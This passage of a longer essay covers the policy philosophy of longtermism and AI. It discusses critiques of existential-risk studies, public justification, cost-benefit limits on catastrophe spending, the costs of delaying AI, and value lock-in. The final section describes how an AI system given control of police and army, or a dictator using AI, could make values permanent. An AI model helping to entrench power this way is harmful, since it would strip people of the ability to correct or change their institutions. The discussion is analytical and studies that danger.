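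Defining existential catastrophe to include permanent stagnation can change a decision about AI. Suppose that a permanent ban on superintelligence would remove a 10 percent risk of extinction but create an 11 percent chance that humanity remained forever in a fair and comfortable society below technological maturity. The probability of avoiding existential catastrophe would be 90 percent without the ban and 89 percent with it. Bostrom's maxipok rule would therefore oppose the ban, even though the expected number of deaths without it would be 820 million people now alive. A sensible official would probably abandon the rule here because she thought extinction was much worse than stagnation, a judgement that the definition leaves out.

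Ord defines existential risk more neutrally, as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and leaves it to later generations to work out what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is, and that Ord's own examples reveal his idea. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and he writes about settling space with great enthusiasm. Cremer and Kemp find Bostrom's older definition better in one respect, because readers can see the values in it and reject them.

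None of this weakens the case for preventing extinction. Cremer and Kemp say there is a strong case that people with many different values should care about extinction. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. An AI system that killed everyone would be a catastrophe on both her view and Bostrom's.

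The two views would disagree about how much to give up to prevent extinction, since Bostrom's would accept a far longer delay to AI for the same gain in safety. A government could truthfully tell its citizens that everybody opposes extinction, and then use the astronomical figures to decide how much they must sacrifice.

### Money and access

The third step of the charge is that governments already listen to a small group with rich supporters. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and by Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. It had also given over $14 million to the institute where Cremer worked. A report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk, Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work when he was Britain's prime minister, and a think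 tank passed the field's advice to British officials. Cremer and Kemp regard the field as elitist because its members are not representative of humanity.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) gives an American example. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on a comprehensive AI policy.

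These facts show access, but not what officials did with the advice. If longtermists hoped to write astronomical stakes into law, they have had little success, since none of the main AI proposals compared earlier depended on far-future value. Donors may still have influenced which dangers officials consider, which would be hard to detect by reading statutes. But dominating a research field does not give a group control of a legislature, where companies, unions and voters press their own claims.

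Cremer and Kemp also criticise the content of the advice. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the coming century, yet he recommended research on how to build advanced AI safely and did not recommend delaying or stopping it. They suspect that he and others assume that nobody can stop technology. Their counterexample is weather warfare, which the United States tried in Vietnam. A 1976 treaty banned it, and research into it seems to have declined.

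This criticism is dated. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp feared that techno-utopians would push everyone toward a dangerous technology. Yudkowsky and Soares now call for a worldwide ban on the most dangerous AI research, and tens of thousands of people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Someone who fears imposed values therefore has the opposite outcome to worry about too. For example, a patient waiting for a cure may now fear that people worried about extinction will keep it from her.

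### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the harm that a response to a danger can itself cause. They worry most about emergency powers. In an emergency, governments often suspend ordinary laws and escape the supervision of courts and parliaments, and temporary measures then become permanent. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions later supported much of the country's surveillance network. If greater fear justifies greater powers, the fear of human extinction could justify almost any emergency power.

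Cremer and Kemp's best precedent is nuclear weapons. Because a war might start within minutes, the United States gave the president sole authority to launch its missiles. It also greatly increased military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp argue that these changes made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disasters.

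Cremer and Kemp see the same tendency in Bostrom's writing. Besides considering surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", he has argued that a country may sometimes have to attack another to stop it from developing a technology that threatens extinction. Cremer and Kemp point out that armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states create many of the gravest dangers, and that these same organisations would run the surveillance.

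The historical examples support a narrower conclusion than the charge needs. Fear for people alive at the time was enough to bring about the Patriot Act and presidential control of nuclear missiles, and nobody adopted either for the sake of trillions of future people. A government that believed AI might kill its citizens next year could also abuse its powers without being longtermist.

Astronomical stakes remove the upper limit on what such a government could justify. An official who cares only about the eight billion people alive today must at some point admit that a measure takes more lives than it saves. If she counts 10²⁴ future lives and adds up the benefits, she may never reach that point. Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach could recommend sacrificing a billion living people for an infinitesimally better chance of an intergalactic utopia, although they do not accuse most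 of its followers of wanting to do so.

### Utopian ends and coercion

The philosopher Émile Torres makes this worry central to a broader attack on longtermism. In essays published in 2021, Torres argued that people who expected to build a utopia have repeatedly used it to excuse violence, since almost any crime looks small beside an endless good. Most believers would never act on this reasoning, but a few powerful ones would be enough to cause such violence. Cremer and Kemp share the concern and compare the approach to communism, which Stalin used to justify a brutal dictatorship although Marx had not intended it that way.

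Utopian hopes have sometimes led to atrocities, which is a reason for caution, but they do not always do so. Many people with such hopes have founded communes and harmed nobody. Greaves and MacAskill's side-constraints would also rule out atrocities, but only for people who think those constraints hold no matter how much is at stake.

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, joined Torres in a 2024 paper that applies the criticism to AI companies. They criticize what they call the "TESCREAL bundle", after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlapping movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence, and they trace the movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, those who promise that AI will bring paradise and those who warn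 that it will kill everyone belong to the same tradition. They would prefer engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, arguing that nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

The label covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, while some of his opponents in the same circles want to build superintelligence as soon as they can. A minister who knows only that the label applies to an adviser can therefore predict little about the advice she will get.

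Criticizing someone's philosophy also doesn't show that the danger they describe is small. Whether a superhuman AI would kill people depends on how engineers build it and how it behaves. If every longtermist gave up the view tomorrow, the risk to people now alive would be the same. Gebru and Torres's point about testing is more useful for assessing that risk than their history of ideas, and it would hold even if the history were wrong.

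### AlgorithmWatch's narrower complaint

Loi and colleagues wrote their paper as a position statement for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the harm done by automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they agree that future people matter. But they reject artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of policy and object to how longtermists set priorities.

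One objection is that estimates of AI risk are falsely precise. We can learn the odds of a coin toss by tossing coins, but a survey of experts about an unprecedented technology only collects opinions. Multiplying such an opinion by trillions of lives makes it look like a measurement. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the result as exact, but it doesn't show that the risk is low or give a government reliable grounds for ignoring it.

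They also describe an "illusion of neutrality". A policy focused on extinction seems neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction, but a method that counts lives has no obvious place for dignity or basic rights. In their view, such concerns are set aside because they are hard to quantify, without anyone having to show that they matter less.

Loi and colleagues argue that longtermists may also overlook dangers that are harder to model. For example, human rights violations can weaken a democracy, a weakened democracy may fail to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate may be unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues admit that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research. A longtermist could accept the whole argument and conclude that she should do more to protect democracy, so the disagreement is about means.

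Their claim that longtermists focus on risks that do not threaten AI companies' business also has not held up well. They argue that AI either stays under control or ends the world and makes profits irrelevant. But the American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 show that fear of dangerous capabilities can disrupt a company's business long before any extinction.

AlgorithmWatch's alternative starts with rights and public participation. Its staff develop assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, have tested safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and report on data centres and the workers who train AI. Loi and colleagues also want robust guardrails for an uncertain future, but they do not say how much effort should go into these compared with addressing present harms.

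### Separating the science from the values

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work between scientists and philosophers. Scientists would study how likely global catastrophes are and how they could lead to extinction. Philosophers would separately ask how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. An engineer would then not need to decide how many people ought to live in the next billion years before estimating the chance that an AI system kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp accept that no risk analysis can be free of values, so they also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly.

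Cremer and Kemp want the field to borrow from climate science and disaster research, where experts study how exposed and vulnerable a society is as well as the hazards it faces. Above all, they want researchers with more varied values, and they want citizens' assemblies to discuss policy recommendations before the wider public approves or rejects them. Ordinary people will bear the risks, and Cremer and Kemp think the public would almost certainly veto any plan to sacrifice a billion people.

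They also argue that democracies make better decisions. They rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a group of individually more able ones. Schmidt and Barrett point out that such results require every member to be competent enough. Questions about the far future may be too hard for ordinary citizens to meet that condition. They may also be too hard for experts, which would be a reason to consult a diverse crowd after all. The theorem doesn't establish which of these is true of AI.

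Some longtermists and their critics have agreed on part of this programme. Researchers who met at a workshop in May 2023, organised by the two institutes where Cremer and Kemp had worked, drew up the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). The 18 signatories included Thorstad and Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's. The signatories disagree about strong longtermism and even about what existential risk means, but they argue that the evidence is too sparse to settle on one approach, that disagreement can produce new ideas, and that people with different values can form broader political coalitions. They want a wider community to decide which research receives support, so that a few funders have less control. They expect this to take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

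When Futerman posted the statement on a forum for effective altruists, one reader complained that it never said which neglected views deserved another look. A second reader doubted that the signatories wanted more homophobes or supporters of Donald Trump in the field, and concluded that they were asking for more left-wing politics. Futerman called this an accusation of bad faith. The second reader was unfair about motives but had found a gap in the statement, since a community that welcomes different values still needs some way to decide which ones it may exclude.

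### Laws that people can reasonably accept

Political philosophers face the same problem when they ask whose objections should be able to stop a law. Many accept the public justification principle, under which governments may use their power only in ways they can justify to every reasonable person. Barrett and Schmidt (2024) apply this principle to coercive laws in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*. On many versions of the principle, a law is justified if each reasonable person considers it better than having no law on the matter, even if some would prefer a different law.

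The principle supports a version of the charge against longtermism that would hold even if longtermism were true, regardless of who funds the field or how many people agree with it. If the only case for a coercive AI policy is that trillions of people might otherwise never exist, the government cannot justify the policy to citizens who think that merely possible people have no claim on them. These citizens are reasonable, and Barrett and Schmidt decline to exclude them because philosophers defend such views in serious academic debate.

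Many AI policies would pass this test. On the convergence version of the principle, people may accept a law for different reasons. A longtermist could support safety tests to protect the far future, while her neighbour supports them to protect his children. The stricter consensus version counts only reasons that everyone recognises, but preventing the deaths of living people is one of them. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that governments may be able to justify efforts to prevent extinction to the public, since extinction also threatens people alive today.

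The difficulty arises when the case for a policy depends on future people. A ten-year halt that lowered the risk of extinction by only one percentage point might be such a policy. Even a halt that benefited living people on average might fail the test, because the government would have to justify it to the woman who will die before the cure arrives. She might accept a law that slowed the most dangerous research but spared medical AI, though she has little reason to accept an indefinite ban on all AI research.

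Longtermists can answer that a policy of ignoring future people also rests on contested values. The public justification principle forbids laws that some reasonable people reject, but it does not require governments to pass the laws that everyone could accept. When citizens can't agree, no law passes and companies keep building AI. That outcome favours people who want speed and favours the living over future people, and reasonable people reject both preferences. Many philosophers reply that coercion needs a justification and that leaving people alone does not. But launching a system that might kill everyone is not leaving people alone, so anyone who demands public justification for a ban should also demand it for the launch.

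Future people also have no voice in deciding what counts as acceptable. Schmidt and Barrett discuss the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it or be represented, which might include later generations. On a rival view, only those whom the decision binds should be included. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments don't rule future people, who can repeal any law they dislike. This is a good answer for most laws, but it fails if an AI system or a dictator fixes the world's institutions permanently, because nobody could then repeal anything.

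Barrett and Schmidt try to be fair to both sides by comparing two mistakes a government could make. It might enforce a law that is morally wrong, or fail to enforce one that is right. They see reasons to fear the first mistake more. If reasonable people object to a law, there is a fair chance they are right. Many moral theories also treat coercion as bad in itself, while no plausible theory says the same of failing to coerce. But if far-future people matter, the second mistake could be enormous. They conclude that governments should treat public justification as a weighty rule that very high stakes can override. The rule should carry more weight when more people object to a law and when their objections are stronger.

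The exception could easily apply more often than the rule. Barrett and Schmidt weigh each moral theory by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. Suppose an official gives total utilitarianism only a 1 percent chance of being right and expects a future of 10²⁴ lives. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a million would still count as saving 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times the present population, and the objections of everyone alive could not outweigh it. Cremer and Kemp had already observed that methods of this kind tend to let total utilitarianism prevail once large future populations are counted.

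Legitimacy, the right to rule, may be harder to override. On the common theories, a government has this right because the governed consent, because it follows a fair democratic procedure, or because it can justify its laws to reasonable citizens. Schmidt and Barrett say that legitimacy's conflict with longtermism "seems stark", since most citizens have not consented to longtermist priorities or voted for them. The philosopher Ross Mittiga argues that a grave enough emergency, such as climate change, can make otherwise illegitimate measures legitimate, and longtermists could extend his argument to AI. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that many theorists would agree with him. Few think that a government can earn the right to rule by doing enough good, even though it can lose that right by behaving terribly. They add that longtermists should distrust a state that declares a permanent emergency, because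 such a state might lock in bad values for a very long time.

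## Longtermists who would limit the argument's role in government

Some longtermists accept that most citizens have not agreed to longtermist priorities, so they would limit what governments do for the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that a democracy should spend on preventing catastrophes only what its citizens are willing to pay. They propose that governments rely on cost-benefit analysis, which values a policy's effects by what citizens would pay for them. Their paper is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which also contains Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism.

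### The overshoot

Shulman and Thornley see two problems with offering governments the usual longtermist argument. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also justify too much, including not only the larger safety budgets that longtermists usually request but also extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minute reductions in risk.

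Shulman and Thornley call a policy based on this premise a strong longtermist policy. In their examples, a government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on any technology that added even slightly to existential risk. It could also build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. They expect such a government to lose the support of most of its citizens, so they conclude that no democracy could adopt the policy and keep it.

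Ord disputed this in 2023, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* He pointed out that someone can think people matter equally whenever they live without demanding vast sacrifices from the present generation, just as someone can think foreigners matter equally without demanding that her country give everything away. A longtermist can accept limits on what a government may force people to give up. Ord himself had suggested that the world might eventually spend a modest share of its income, about 1 percent, on protecting its future.

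He also argued that many moral views treat it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity. Someone who accepts Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the generations may feel a duty not to break a chain 10,000 generations long. That duty doesn't become a trillion times stronger if the Virgo Supercluster turns out to have room for a trillion times more people.

Thornley, who replied for both of them, agreed that such arguments do not call for too much spending, but objected that they set no limit on it. A budget office has to know how much a programme must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs, and a duty to past generations doesn't provide that figure. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that officials need some limit on spending, and Ord's 1 percent would be one.

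### What citizens would pay for their own safety

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the coming century they use Ord's estimates of a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the total is about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the AI figure is the most speculative.

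They then assemble a package of measures for the United States. Its components cost $319.6 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of the money would go toward pandemic defenses, including about $176 billion for things like vaccines and protective equipment, and $122 billion for a network to check waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, and so would measures against nuclear war.

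Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This means it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the possible worlds that fit our present evidence. No experiment supports this number, but they think it is a low bar and ask the reader to agree.

To put a price on the benefit, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation uses a main figure of $11.8 million and a range that starts at about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure. Because a global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. For 330 million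 Americans, this gives

0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives, and

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.

They also assume that the government pays the full cost immediately and that nobody becomes safer until the decade ends, and they discount the benefit at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that American regulators recommend. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost even if people not yet born are left out.

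Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the package's benefits more than five times its cost. If they also use the department's main figure for the value of a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits reach $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

Ord doubted that the cautious version would persuade a finance ministry. He argued that a package that barely passes a cost-benefit test on average probably contains parts that fail, and that analysts dislike large decisions that rest on guesswork. Thornley conceded that a fuller analysis would have to examine the parts separately, but thought each part would probably pass on more reasonable assumptions.

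The pandemic and AI parts of the package are easier to defend than the average suggests. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no past AI catastrophe to base a similar estimate on, but the AI measures are cheap. Even on the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe over the decade by one part in 65,000.

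Smaller countries have less reason to act alone. Ord noted that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and puts about a fifth as much value on each life saved, so the same package would have a benefit-cost ratio 25 times lower there. A ratio of 20 in the United States would become 0.8 in Britain. Shulman and Thornley suggest that several countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that the case is weaker than it looks if it depends on them.

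### Paying for refuges

Some projects would do little for present people but might help humanity recover from a disaster. Shulman and Thornley call these pure longtermist goods, and their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save so few people alive today that it would probably fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

These longtermists would let citizens decide how much the government spends on humanity's long-term survival. Many people will pay to protect forests they never visit, and the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that governments should count what people would pay to uphold such moral commitments. American officials have sometimes done so. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.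 If each American would pay $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges.

Longtermists would then have to persuade people. Shulman and Thornley are hopeful, because protecting the environment went from a fringe cause to a major moral priority in about six decades. But if citizens heard the arguments and still didn't want to pay for refuges, the government wouldn't build any.

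Ord thought cost-benefit analysis was a poor way to persuade anyone outside the civil service, since it bores many voters and repels others, while appeals to future generations can inspire them. Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a test for policies and did not mind which arguments people used to win support for them. A politician may therefore talk about our descendants, as long as her policy would also pass the test. This answers Ord's point about campaigning, but it requires some discipline from politicians, because a moving speech could also win support for a policy that fails the test.

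### What a delay to AI would have to achieve

Shulman and Thornley's package does not include slowing AI down. They list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy, since it might cost people cures and better products, but they don't estimate its price. Their method can be extended to do this. Lowering the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point is worth

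0.01 × 330 million × $11.8 million ≈ $39 trillion

to Americans, before any discounting. That is about $118,000 each. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gets a similar $100,000 from a slightly lower value of life. He points out that this is more than a year's GDP per person, but that it pays for the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Still, agencies usually base the value of a life on what people pay to avoid risks of around one in 10,000. People may not be able to pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large, so $39 trillion may be too high.

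The cost of a delay includes lost growth. Suppose consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without advanced AI and by 10 percent with it. If AI arrives a year late, consumption will be about 8 percent lower in every later year than without the delay. How much this matters depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The table shows the total cost to Americans of a one-year delay over 40 years, without discounting, starting from Jones's figure of $56,000 of consumption per person.

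| Growth with AI | If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich | If it is worth a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent a year | $15 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 10 percent a year | $58 trillion | $14 trillion |

A delay also means more deaths if AI would have improved medicine. On the population projections that Shulman and Thornley use, about 2.1 million Americans now alive will die each year from causes other than a global catastrophe. A year's delay costs another $25 trillion if AI would have saved all of them, or $2.5 trillion if it would have saved a tenth.

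A one-year delay therefore costs Americans between about $10 trillion and $84 trillion. To be worth it, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by between a quarter of a percentage point and just over two points. These figures are rough, and they leave out one reason to delay. The longer and richer AI could make people's lives, the more they would lose by dying in a catastrophe.

The most important unknown is how much safer a year's delay would make AI. A delay that lowered the risk by three percentage points would pass on all of these assumptions, while one that lowered it by a tenth of a point would fail on all of them. If researchers wasted the extra year, or a rival country carried on, the delay would achieve little however dangerous AI was.

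If the reduction in risk is close to one point, the decision depends on the other estimates. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) studies how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that halving death rates would raise the risk worth accepting from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. People who already have plenty to spend would thus value medical progress more than extra income. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of his model for effective altruists, allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

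Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, even when money loses its value slowly, a planner would give up 70 percent or more of each year's consumption to cut the risk of immediate extinction from 10 percent to zero. When it loses value faster, the planner would either decide not to build the technology or give up almost all consumption to remove the risk. The paper compares extinction with an indefinite life of plenty, so people in its model have much more to lose than the 40 years assumed in the table.

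For a longer halt, the test can give a very different result from the astronomical view. Suppose that a ten-year halt lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, that AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, and that it would have raised growth only to 4 percent. If a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the halt costs about $88 trillion, more than twice the value of the extra safety. It fails the test because of the lost growth. If we counted only lives, it would pass, because it would save 3.3 million Americans in expectation, while about 2.1 million would die for lack of better medicine.

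Shulman and Thornley's proposal doesn't limit citizens' concern for humanity's survival to refuges, so someone could still use that concern to support the halt. But in this example, each American would need to be willing to pay about $150,000 more than the halt is worth to their own safety, and few people have that much to give.

### Does the rule give up much safety?

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting their rule, because it would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. The best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research, are also cheap ways to save people alive today, so a government following the rule would already fund them. Further spending achieves less, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove.

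They illustrate this with an invented example. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

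The example supports diminishing returns, but not the claim that the difference is small. A government that funded only the measure that passed a cost-benefit test would remove 0.5 points of risk, while one that funded both measures would remove 0.75. The cost-benefit rule would then achieve two-thirds of the stronger policy's risk reduction.

Jones's model gives a similar result for AI. He assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction, which no amount of spending could lower below 0.5 percent. He finds that people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. If they also valued one future generation the size of the present population, they should spend 29.5 percent, which would lower it to 0.56 percent. The selfish policy therefore achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction.

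Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the danger and the effectiveness of spending. The average selfish budget was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. A strong longtermist would often still spend heavily in those cases, because she would consider even a tiny gain in safety worth the money. The gain would be small, which fits Shulman and Thornley's argument. We should be careful about treating the model as evidence of diminishing returns, since Jones built them into his equation for how risk responds to spending.

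On Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, their package would lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe from 1.85 percent to 1.35 percent. Their claim holds only if a government willing to do much more could remove little of the remaining risk. This seems plausible if doing more means building underground colonies and funding more expensive monitoring. It is much less plausible if slowing AI down would reduce the danger more than any affordable research programme, because a government following the rule might then reject a halt that a strong longtermist would accept immediately. The claim is therefore weakest for AI, which Ord considers the largest of these risks.

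### Unacceptable, or only unworkable

Shulman and Thornley call a strong longtermist policy "democratically unacceptable", by which they mean that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. Ord found the phrase misleading because it suggests there is something undemocratic about acting for future people. Voters elect representatives partly to exercise judgement, and people admire leaders who helped to end slavery before the public demanded it. He thought "democratically infeasible" would be more accurate.

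Thornley agreed that speaking up for future generations is not undemocratic. But he and Shulman had chosen the stronger word because they also thought it would be wrong for a government to spend far more than the present generation would be willing to pay. Ord objected that governments often spend a little too much on safety, for example $10 million on a measure that saves a tenth of a life, and that nobody calls this undemocratic. Thornley accepted the example and said that a policy is unacceptable only if it exceeds citizens' willingness to pay by both a large factor and a large total amount.

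Their definition is a prediction about what voters will tolerate, but the word also expresses a moral judgement that needs its own defence. The prediction could become false if longtermists persuaded enough people. It also gives no protection against officials who can avoid the voters, for instance by using emergency powers or keeping a programme secret.

Shulman and Thornley worry that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" might use the government to burden living people, and that other citizens might shut longtermists out of politics for fear of this. So they want longtermists to commit to the rule, in private lobbying as well as in public, and to support laws that would build it into government decisions. They want longtermists to keep to it even after the government has funded everything that passes the test.

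Shulman and Thornley compare longtermists' position to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him home only if he expects the man to pay him afterwards. Once home, the man would have no selfish reason to pay, so the driver will leave him in the desert if he can tell that the man would break his promise. Longtermists similarly need other people's cooperation now, and will get it only if others believe they won't demand more once they have influence. Shulman and Thornley also cite respect for fellow citizens' preferences as a moral reason.

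That moral reason is longtermists' main reason to keep the promise when they could get away with breaking it. Someone who believes that 10²⁴ lives are at stake and expects to gain secret control of AI policy has a strong incentive to pretend she will keep the promise. Laws that let courts and legislatures check her decisions would protect the public better than her word.

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test and still be unacceptable to voters. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $120 a year, but Jones's baseline of 15.8 percent of GDP would cost more than $13,000. A government that tried to collect this would probably lose the next election, even though the calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. The test also adds up gains and losses across the population, so a delay that helps most citizens can pass it but fail the public justification principle,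 because the delay deprives a dying patient of her last chance of a cure.

Voters might also want a policy that fails the test. Suppose a party promised a ten-year halt to advanced AI, explained that it would make people poorer, and won an election and then re-election. The halt would be democratically acceptable by Shulman and Thornley's definition, since a democracy had adopted it and kept it. But if it cost more than citizens would pay, even counting their concern for humanity's future, it would fail the test, and longtermists who had committed themselves to the rule could not have campaigned for it.

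## Longtermists who favour pluralism and keeping options open

While Shulman and Thornley would limit what governments spend on the far future, other longtermists want people today to decide less about what that future should be like. They accept that the stakes are astronomical, but they think our ideas about what is valuable may be badly wrong, and that higher stakes make it worse to base the whole future on a mistake. A European king writing permanent laws for the galaxy in 1700 would probably have allowed slavery. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society would look like in a world with advanced AI.

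Economists use the term "option value" for the worth of keeping a choice open until we know more. Here the choice is what to do with the universe, and the danger is lock-in, a state in which one set of values or institutions stays fixed for a very long time.

### Safety first, then reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity should first reach what he calls existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then hold a Long Reflection, a patient collective discussion of what its potential is, before it chooses a future and builds it. By Bostrom's arithmetic, waiting would lose very little, since a thousand years of discussion would use up a millionth of a billion-year future.

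Cremer and Kemp doubt that the first two steps can come in this order, because nobody could tell whether humanity's potential was safe until the Long Reflection had worked out what that potential was. They concede that some cases are easy. Almost no one wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many futures that people might reasonably want.

The harder cases concern societies that survive. Ord presumably wants to keep only good options open, since nobody needs to preserve the possibility of a permanent dystopia. But then somebody has to decide which futures are dystopias before the reflection starts. A transhumanist might see a worldwide ban on human enhancement technology as dystopian, while her neighbour might see it as a basic protection.

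As a partial way out, Cremer and Kemp suggest first listing the dystopias that most moral views would reject. This is easier than agreeing on humanity's potential, and Ord could adopt it without giving up his sequence. The first step would then guard against extinction and perhaps permanent tyranny, and the ban on enhancement would wait. People would still have to choose a speed for technology in the meantime, and no speed is neutral between transhumanists, who see slow progress as a risk, and others who see fast progress as one.

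Cremer and Kemp also object to the word "we". Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, "we will have time to think", and they ask who would do the steering. Even Covid-19, a much smaller crisis than the ones Ord has in mind, divided people over what a good society should ask of its members. Ord's defenders can point out that somebody steers under every proposal. If governments do nothing about AI, a few companies will decide how much risk everyone runs. This is true, but it doesn't give the people who would steer under Ord's plan any authority to do so. They would have to get that authority some other way, such as through the citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp want.

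### How values could become permanent

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people in power tend to entrench their own values. A crusade launched by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed scores of Catholics.

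Mary's policy did not outlast her by long. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence could remove each of these obstacles. A dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. It could store copies of the system in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. A dictator could also live indefinitely, perhaps as a digital copy of himself, or design new citizens who approve of him, so that he would not need to spy on them.

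MacAskill takes his preferred definition of lock-in from a paper by Shulman, Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. Under this definition, powerful people might come to hold many different values before lock-in. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any outside it. Society could still change a great deal even then.

People with good intentions may also want this. If you could make democracy permanent, leaving it open to a future fascist takeover might seem reckless. Rulers may also be able to make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can probably stay in office for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that took control of AI for a short emergency could therefore start a process that nobody later manages to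 stop.

MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement that relies on AGI arriving within decades and setting off an explosion of new technology. Someone who expects slower progress would see less reason to worry now about permanent institutions.

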